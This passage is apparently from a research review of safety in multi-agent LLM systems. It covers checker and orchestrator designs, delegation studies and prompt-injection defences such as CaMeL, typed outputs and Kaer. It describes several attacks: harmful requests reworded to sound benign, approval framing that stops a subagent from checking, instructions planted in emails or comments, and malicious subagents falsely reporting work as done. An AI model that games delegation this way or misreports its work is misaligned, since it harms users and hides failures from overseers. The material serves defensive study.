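
If two checkers must both approve a request, either one can stop a harmful request by refusing it. But if one approval is enough, a refused request goes to the other checker, which may approve it, so adding a second checker makes the system less safe than having one.

An orchestrator that looks for another subagent after a refusal turns its subagents into a polyarchy, even if the system is drawn as a hierarchy. With three subagents to try, a harmful request gets past at least one of them 66 percent of the time, and with five, 83 percent. If the orchestrator also has to approve the request first, and approves 30 percent of harmful requests, the system lets through about 20 percent with three subagents and 25 percent with five. To keep the rate at 9 percent, the software has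 to treat any refusal as final, or at least refer the task to a person.

Requiring agreement is not always worthwhile. Moving from "either is enough" to "both must agree" stops another 42 percent of harmful requests but also refuses another 18 percent of safe ones. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, the stricter rule is worthwhile only if letting a harmful request through is more than about 430 times as bad as refusing a safe one. That seems easily true of sending customer data to a stranger but probably not of sending a slightly rude email, so a company may want the stricter rule only for some actions.

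The calculation also assumes that the checkers make different mistakes. If two copies of one model always misjudge the same requests, 30 percent of the harmful ones get through under either rule. If a subagent's instructions are so narrow that it approves everything, the hierarchy lets through at least the 30 percent that the orchestrator would miss alone. Sah and Stiglitz stress that people never communicate everything they know, so what each judge can see depends on the organisation. A second checker needs to see enough of the original request to judge it independently.

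*Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (2026) applies a similar idea to agents without a hierarchy. It proposes dividing decisions so that at least *k* agents are responsible for any harmful outcome. With *k* = 2, a single rogue agent can't cause the harm. Peers can therefore have a rule that lets one agent prevent harm, but a designer has to build it in.

### Newer tests of delegation

GPT-4o came out in 2024, so Arora and colleagues' rates may be a poor guide to current systems. Two studies from 2026 used newer models, but both tested an agent that delegates to another, and neither included a peer-to-peer design.

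*Operational Reframing and Approval-Framed Delegation in Multi-Agent LLM Safety* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates changes that most comparisons mix together. A harmful request can be worded to sound harmless, as when "print the Stripe secret key" becomes "validate Stripe credential mount". A planner may refuse the request or turn it into steps, and the agent that carries out the steps may be told that the planner has already approved them. The researchers wrote 30 harmful requests in both versions and ran each combination three times. The models only wrote replies and had no real tools.

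GPT-4o-mini complied with 43.3 percent of the plain requests when it received them directly. Rewording the requests to sound harmless raised compliance to 64.4 percent, but when the reworded requests went through a planner running on Claude Haiku 4.5, the planner's refusals brought compliance back down to 43.3 percent. GPT-4o-mini complied 6.3 percent of the time after the planner refused and 78.6 percent of the time when the planner produced steps. The planner probably let through the milder requests, which would explain part of the higher rate.

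So the planner protected the system by refusing, and there was no sign that its rewriting helped. In Sah and Stiglitz's terms, telling the second agent that the planner has "validated and approved" a task encourages it to stop acting as a checker. When Liu and colleagues instead told that agent to evaluate the task independently, compliance fell sharply.

Ying, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Delegated Misalignment*, gave 49 harmful tasks to six models. Each model first worked alone and then as a principal that could delegate to a second copy of itself. The table gives the number of tasks out of 49:

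| Model | Completed alone | Delegated with the harmful purpose intact | Second copy completed what it received |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15 | 32 | 38 |
| Qwen3-Max | 7 | 15 | 31 |
| GPT-5 | 11 | 1 | 18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 1 | 14 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 12 | 8 | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 3 | 2 |

Delegation appears to have made the results much worse for DeepSeek and Qwen. The results for Gemini and Kimi changed too little to tell whether it had an effect. GPT-5's results are harder to interpret because the last column counts completed instructions even if the principal had rewritten them to remove the harm. But when the second copy had simulated tools, GPT-5 used one maliciously in 17 of the 49 tasks, so the rewriting can't have removed all the harm.

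Unlike the lone agents, the principals also worked under pressure, such as a deadline, which may explain some of the increase.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 became safer with a second agent, even though the principal refused less often. When the second agent, another copy of the model, had tools, the principal refused outright in 16 tasks instead of 35. But the second copy refused in 32 and never made a malicious tool call. Ying and colleagues conclude that the principal is the critical control point, but this result suggests that the agent holding the tools can matter as much.

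### Which design is easier to monitor

Xiong, Liu and colleagues write in *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (2026) that hierarchical supervision "localizes responsibility and makes oversight tractable", and that peer-to-peer collaboration is harder to audit. This is an expert judgement, because their paper reviews protocols and system designs and contains no measurements.

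An auditor has fewer conversations to read in a hierarchy. Ten agents have 45 conversations if every pair talks, but only nine if one orchestrator talks to each of the others. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) points out that the harm in a divided task may not show in any one subagent's record. The orchestrator's record keeps the parts of the task together, so an auditor can recognise the harm there. In a peer-to-peer design, the agents may divide a task in conversations that no single agent sees in full.

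But a central log doesn't require a central orchestrator. Peers can be required to send all their messages through the same logging software, which can record 45 conversations as well as nine, and a monitor can search the records together. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) gives a hypothetical example with 45 agents, in which technical support passes a problem to account management, which passes it back. Each handoff looks reasonable, but the pooled records show work returning to agents that had already handled it, with five agents involved in an issue that should need one or two.

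Xiong and colleagues themselves note that an orchestrator may receive a "Low Risk" summary from another agent, and that current protocols give it no way to demand proof of which data that agent analysed. If another company runs the agent, the agent's work is hidden in either design. A hierarchy makes it clearer who assigned the work, which helps in deciding who is responsible, but finding out what happened is harder.

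Researchers could settle which design is easier to monitor by planting the same faults in both, giving auditors the same kind of log and the same amount of time, and counting how many faults the auditors find in each, but none of these papers does this.

### Orchestrators that other agents can't see

The claim that a hierarchy makes responsibility clear depends on people and agents knowing who is in charge. In *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders*, Fukui (2026) compared groups of five Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents with a visible leader, a hidden orchestrator or no leader. The hidden orchestrator edited and redistributed messages, which the other agents received as updates to team policy without knowing that an orchestrator existed.

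In the first of two tasks, an automated system made increasingly coercive demands on the group. Fukui scored each run on a "dissociation index", which rises with the share of private monologue and with protective language, and falls with sexual language. With a long set of ethical instructions, groups with a hidden orchestrator scored about one standard deviation higher than groups with a visible leader. Groups with a visible leader did not differ significantly from those with no leader.

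The index is a weak measure of danger. It relies on keyword counts, and it rises whenever an agent writes more privately and speaks less in public, which an agent instructed to work behind the scenes would do anyway. The workers also scored higher, but by much less than the orchestrator. The main results come from one model, and Fukui registered the hypotheses after collecting part of the data, though before analysing any.

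In the second task, the agents reviewed a software specification with three planted errors. Every group, with or without a hidden orchestrator, found at least one. Fukui takes this as a sign that output checks can miss a change inside the group. It could equally mean that the change did no harm, or that the task was too easy for any harm to show.

The experiment's design does illustrate a problem for audits. Much of the hidden orchestrator's writing was private, so an auditor reading only the messages between agents would have missed it. The workers also couldn't tell that another agent had edited the policy updates they received. Anthropic's and OpenAI's tools don't have to work this way. Recording each message's real author, the remedy for forged labels, would also help here.

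## Limiting what the orchestrator reads and what it may do

Hostile text does most of its damage when the model that reads it can also order consequential actions, whether agents work in a hierarchy or as peers. Privilege separation divides these jobs between a component that reads text from untrusted sources but can do very little, and another that can act but never reads that text. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to a 2003 design for operating systems, in which the unprivileged parts of a program had to go through a narrow interface to reach anything sensitive.

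### Two models and a controller

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed doing the same with language models. A privileged model takes the user's request and chooses the actions. A quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. A controller between them, which is an ordinary program, runs the tools and stores their results under names such as VAR1.

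Suppose a user asks for a summary of their latest email. The privileged model instructs the controller to fetch the email, which the controller stores as VAR1. The privileged model then requests a summary of VAR1. The controller sends the email to the quarantined model, stores the summary as VAR2, and notifies the privileged model only that the summary is ready. The privileged model then instructs the controller to display VAR2 to the user. An instruction hidden in the email can corrupt the summary, but it never enters the context of the privileged model, which is the one with the tools.

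Willison called the solution "pretty bad". It makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single programming mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model undoes the protection.

Researchers at Google DeepMind later found a gap in the pattern itself. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting. Bob's address is in the meeting notes, so the quarantined model has to extract it. An attacker who can write in the notes can get the model to return a different address, and the controller then sends the document there, even though the assistant has followed the steps it planned.

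### CaMeL, step by step

Google DeepMind's answer was CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning". Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a request to find Bob's address in the user's last email and remind him about tomorrow's meeting:

1. The privileged model reads the request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program fetches the email, has the quarantined model find an address in it, and sends the reminder there.
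2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, starts running the program. It fetches the email and tags it as untrusted.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns an answer, which must have the form of an email address.
4. The interpreter tags the address as untrusted too, because it came from the email.
5. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks the rule for the email tool. If the address is on the user's trusted list, the reminder goes out. Otherwise the user has to approve it.

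Following values in this way is called information-flow tracking. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), the tags record where a value came from and who may read it, and a rule can use both. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) gives the example of a rule that blocks an email containing a confidential document if the recipient isn't allowed to read it, even when a hijacked quarantined model supplied the address. With these tags, the payment tool in the earlier invoice example could have rejected the request.

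What the assistant reads later can still affect a plan fixed in advance. If the program includes a choice, such as sending the reminder only if the meeting is still on, untrusted data can determine the outcome. If the plan is careless, that data can determine almost everything the agent does. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes a test in which the user told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The privileged model wrote a loop with an instruction for each tool, so whoever wrote the file could choose which tools the agent used. Two injections succeeded in that run, which had CaMeL's rules switched off.

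The tags can also be wrong. Suppose a program starts with a trusted recipient and switches to another only if an email is marked urgent. If the email isn't urgent, the recipient may keep its trusted tag, even though the email determined which recipient was used. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that their extension of CaMeL inherits this flaw.

Someone also has to write and update the rules, and users have to judge the exceptions. If users have to give approval often, they may stop looking closely, as Claude Code's users did.

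### CaMeL in systems with an orchestrator

Peters-Gill and colleagues ran their office, banking, messaging and travel tasks on five models, first without a special defence and then with CaMeL in every agent. The average attack success rate fell from 12.9 to 0.2 percent. In every attack that still succeeded, the orchestrator had pasted untrusted text into its instructions to a subagent, as in their attack through Slack.

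Protecting each agent separately can't guarantee that untrusted data stays out of the instructions one agent gives another. A proof shows that in any hierarchy with at least two agents and one tool that returns untrusted data, some request will lead one agent to build another's instructions from that data. The proof assumes only that an agent can use the result of one call in the next, which an orchestrator has to do in most useful work.

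The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each handoff into a message and a set of variables. The subagent's planning model reads the message (for example, "send the provided content to the provided recipient") and can use the variables in its program, but can't read them. The interpreter rejects any message that depends on a tool's output. With this change, none of the attacks succeeded.

CaMeL reduced task completion much more than multi-CaMeL did. On 112 industrial maintenance tasks, putting CaMeL in every agent lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average and 0.85 points for those two. Most failures occurred because the planning model had to commit to a program before it saw any data. A CaMeL agent that finds something unexpected can't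 call another tool, as an ordinary agent could, unless its program already includes a branch for that case.

These figures come from a version with no security rules, since the researchers would have had to choose rules arbitrarily. The tested version therefore doesn't protect Bob's address, which depends on those rules. When *The LLMbda Calculus* reran CaMeL with rules, CaMeL blocked every attack, but the rate of completed tasks fell drastically. With full protection, the loss would therefore probably be greater than 21.6 points.

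The attacks were also fixed in advance. *AutoDojo* (2026) generated new ones and tried them on CaMeL and another defence, DRIFT. In most combinations of model and defence, fewer than 3 percent of the attacks succeeded, compared with 34.7 percent against an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash. Rewording an attack has limited effect when the planning model never reads it. An attacker who understands CaMeL would do better to corrupt the values the plan relies on.

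Later designs try to protect those values while letting more tasks succeed. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports that its system, Randori, has near-perfect security and completes about as many tasks as it would without a defence. *CapLite* (2026), a design for small models, derives its rules from the tools' descriptions, so nobody has to write them. A recipient, account or amount must exactly match something in the user's request. Injected text can't add an action that changes anything or redirect one to a new recipient, though it can still alter dates and the final answer. The matching rule would presumably also block the request about Bob's document, because the user never typed his address.

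### A database agent that can return only a date or a number

An orchestrator that can't read any results can't make decisions that depend on them. Jacob and colleagues therefore let it read a few kinds of value: whole numbers, decimals, yes-or-no answers and choices from a fixed list. These can't contain a sentence written by the attacker, so they can't carry an instruction.

In the company assistant, the orchestrator could ask the database agent how many customers bought the recalled part and when the last one was sold. The agent may return only a number and a date. The customers' addresses go to the email agent as a variable that the orchestrator can't read.

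Suppose a customer enters a request in a comment field to send the customer list to an outside address. The database agent may follow the request, but its output has no field for passing it on. The orchestrator receives only "40" and "3 May 2026". This restriction would have stopped the email attack by Naik and colleagues at the orchestrator. It would also keep out the false error messages that Triedman and colleagues used, if errors also had to come from a fixed list.

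The restricted format protects the orchestrator but doesn't limit what the database agent can do. In the copying attack by Naik and colleagues, the leak didn't depend on that agent's report. Willison's quarantined model has no tools, but the database agent can access the database, so it needs read-only access as well as a restricted format.

Numbers need limits too. A social security number is a nine-digit number, so it would fit into an unrestricted field for counting customers. A long list of numbers could even spell out a sentence letter by letter, which is why Jacob and colleagues cap the length of lists. Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*, allow at most five questions about each piece of hidden text and ten options per multiple-choice question. Five such answers can convey at most

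5 × log₂ 10 ≈ 17 bits,

or three to four letters.

A false value of the right type still gets through. Suppose the recall covers parts sold since January 2025, and the planted comment leads the database agent to report the last sale as 3 May 2024, which is a valid date. The orchestrator finds no affected customers and never instructs the email agent to write to anyone, so 40 people keep a faulty part. The software could reject a date before the part went on sale, but it cannot recognise a plausible wrong date without a second source.

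Nikolić and colleagues looked for attacks of this kind on GitLab, a site where programmers share code. They had a model play an attacker who could set every answer to any valid value. In one case, a user asks the agent to invite Marko to a project called "dotfiles". The agent goes down a list of hidden project names, asks whether each one is "dotfiles", and stops at the first yes. A false yes for the attacker's project makes the agent invite Marko to that project instead. Most of the manipulations they found would only have spoiled the task, but two could have breached security. They suggest asking about all the candidates at once and treating two yeses as a sign of tampering.

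How much useful work a restricted format costs depends on how much the task relies on prose. Jacob and colleagues built three agents with and without the restriction:

| Agent | Tasks completed, before → after | Attacks that succeeded, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 21.8% → 22.4% | 31.7% → 0% |
| Scheduling meetings | 90.0% → 91.0% | 63.0% → 0% |
| Fixing software bugs | 68.3% → 45.0% | 98.9% → 0% |

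The shopping agent received scores for each product review instead of its text, and performed just as well. The bug-fixing agent received a category and a list of suspicious lines of code instead of the bug report, and performed worse because the explanation in the report often matters. The researchers tested each agent against one fixed attack text, but the protection doesn't depend on the wording. They state that their method doesn't prevent deception.

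Nikolić and colleagues hid the parts of web pages that outsiders could have written. On ten purpose-built sites, three models completed about as many tasks as before, at 1.05 to 1.84 times the cost. On GitLab, 4 of 41 kinds of task needed free text, such as a contributor's name, which a person had to approve before the agent could finish. To test security, they strengthened an existing set of attacks, in part by using the target model's reasoning to revise failed ones for up to five rounds. These attacks succeeded in 17 percent of attempts without a defence and in none with the content hidden. The defence depends on correct labels, and when one element that should have been hidden was labelled as trusted, 6 percent of attempts succeeded.

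### Four controls on a six-agent system

A company that can't redesign its agents around a quarantined model can still put controls on the messages and tools it already has. *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, a 2026 workshop paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, tested four such controls on an orchestrator and five agents for retrieval, code, analysis, compliance and output. It tested them against 14 kinds of attack, which came through the user's input, tool results, messages between agents and manipulation of the orchestrator.

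| Control | Reported effect |
|---|---|
| Signed messages that carry a record of their origin | Injection between agents fell by 91% |
| Cleaning text whenever it enters or leaves an agent | Injection through tool results fell by 78% |
| Giving each agent only the tools its role needs | No route to extra privileges remained |
| Alarms for unusual patterns of messages | Caught 84% of attacks that cascade through the orchestrator |

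Together, the controls cut the overall success rate from 31.2 to 4.2 percent. That still leaves about one success in 24 attempts.

Signing messages gives only limited protection. In the study's own scenario, the compliance agent reads a tool result telling it to approve all requests, then sends an approval to the orchestrator. The signature is valid because the approval came from the compliance agent. The record of origin helps only if the receiving software traces the approval back to the tool result and rejects approvals that depend on it.

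The workshop slides give no figure for completed tasks, so the controls' effect on the agents' work is unknown. Cleaning text could easily remove things that an agent needs. The slides report that attackers who adapt to a defence beat single mechanisms more than 85 percent of the time, but they describe no such test of the four controls together, so the 4.2 percent is best read as the rate for attackers who don't know about the controls.

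### Kaer and the revised plan

CaMeL fails many tasks because it can't change its plans when something unexpected happens. But if an orchestrator revises its plan after reading a subagent's explanation of what went wrong, a malicious subagent can use that explanation to influence the new plan. *Kaer* (Mallick, Rose and colleagues, November 2026) lets the orchestrator revise its plan without reading the explanation.

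A subagent that fails has to choose its reasons from a fixed list of conditions, such as "endpoint access denied" or "input artifact absent". The planning model receives only these reasons, the task, the current plan and other trusted information. It can change the plan through seven operations, including repeating a subtask, giving it to another agent and adding a new one, but it can't change completed work. Software then checks that the revised plan uses only tools the user has allowed and that it sends each agent's output only to permitted agents. A gateway blocks any tool call outside the current subtask's permissions.

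The researchers wrote 14 tasks with obstacles that appear only during the work, such as a broken document reader or a figure that turns out to be on a web page. They paired these with 14 goals for an attacker who controls the file-reading agent. They ran each system with each model 70 times normally and 820 times under attack. ControlValve, an earlier defence, fixes which agents may run in which order before the work starts. The table gives the share of tasks completed, then the share of attacks blocked.

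| System | GPT-5.6-sol | GPT-5.6-terra | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magentic-One, no defence | 91.4% / 35.0% | 78.6% / 47.8% | 84.3% / 50.1% |
| ControlValve | 54.3% / 69.8% | 34.3% / 80.4% | 54.3% / 78.7% |
| Kaer with free-text explanations | 74.3% / 75.7% | 60.0% / 76.3% | 51.4% / 72.3% |
| Kaer | 64.3% / 92.3% | 65.7% / 88.0% | 41.4% / 79.9% |

With every model, Kaer blocked the most attacks but completed fewer tasks than Magentic-One. The 70 ordinary runs are five repeats of 14 tasks, so the ten-point gap between Kaer and ControlValve on GPT-5.6-sol could be due to chance. On both GPT models, Kaer solved the same 8 tasks and rarely managed the other 6. Most of those 6 depended on something an agent had discovered, such as where the data was, which the list of conditions could not express.

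The attackers adapted to some extent, since the malicious agent could choose whether to report success or failure, and which failure, according to its goal. An attacker who also knew which repair each condition tends to trigger might get the planning model to send it other agents' results by repeatedly reporting that an input was missing. Mallick and colleagues describe this attack and explain why the permissions and a cap on repairs would limit it, but they did not test it.

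### What the orchestrator no longer notices

One of the attacker's goals needed no planted instruction, only for the file-reading agent to skip its work and report "Done". On GPT-5.6-sol, this ruined the result in 34 percent of attempts against Kaer and in none against Magentic-One, whose orchestrator reads every reply. Magentic-One, the undefended system, was the best at detecting missing work, although it did worst against attacks overall.

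Honest agents cause the same problem. Peters-Gill and colleagues saw subagents return data for a similar machine or period when they couldn't find data for the requested one. The orchestrator's program had been written before the reply arrived, so the program sometimes continued with the wrong data. In the company assistant, an orchestrator that receives only "40" can't tell whether the database agent counted buyers of the recalled part or of the part next to it in the catalogue.

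Another model therefore has to read what the orchestrator doesn't. Mallick and colleagues added a checker that reads the subagent's full output and compares each reported success with the instruction the subagent was given. Hostile text in the output can mislead the checker, but the checker can only accept the work or reject it with reasons from the same fixed list, so the attacker gains no new way to influence the plan.

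When the malicious agent always reported success, the checker raised the share of blocked attacks from 86.6 to 96.8 percent on GPT-5.6-sol, and from 87.0 to 96.8 percent on GPT-5.6-terra. It made little difference to the number of tasks those models completed. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose agents often reported success for faulty work, completed 38 of the 70 ordinary runs with the checker, up from 29 without it. The researchers did not test the checker against attackers who could choose how to report.

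The checker receives the task, the instruction, the earlier results given to the subagent and the subagent's output. It doesn't receive the tool calls or the files the subagent read, so it would probably accept a well-written report based on a forged record. Wang and Mannby's aggregators stopped repeating such errors once they could read the genuine source, and an auditor would need the same access. In Kaer, every tool call already goes through the gateway, which could keep the full record for an auditor without showing any of it to the orchestrator.
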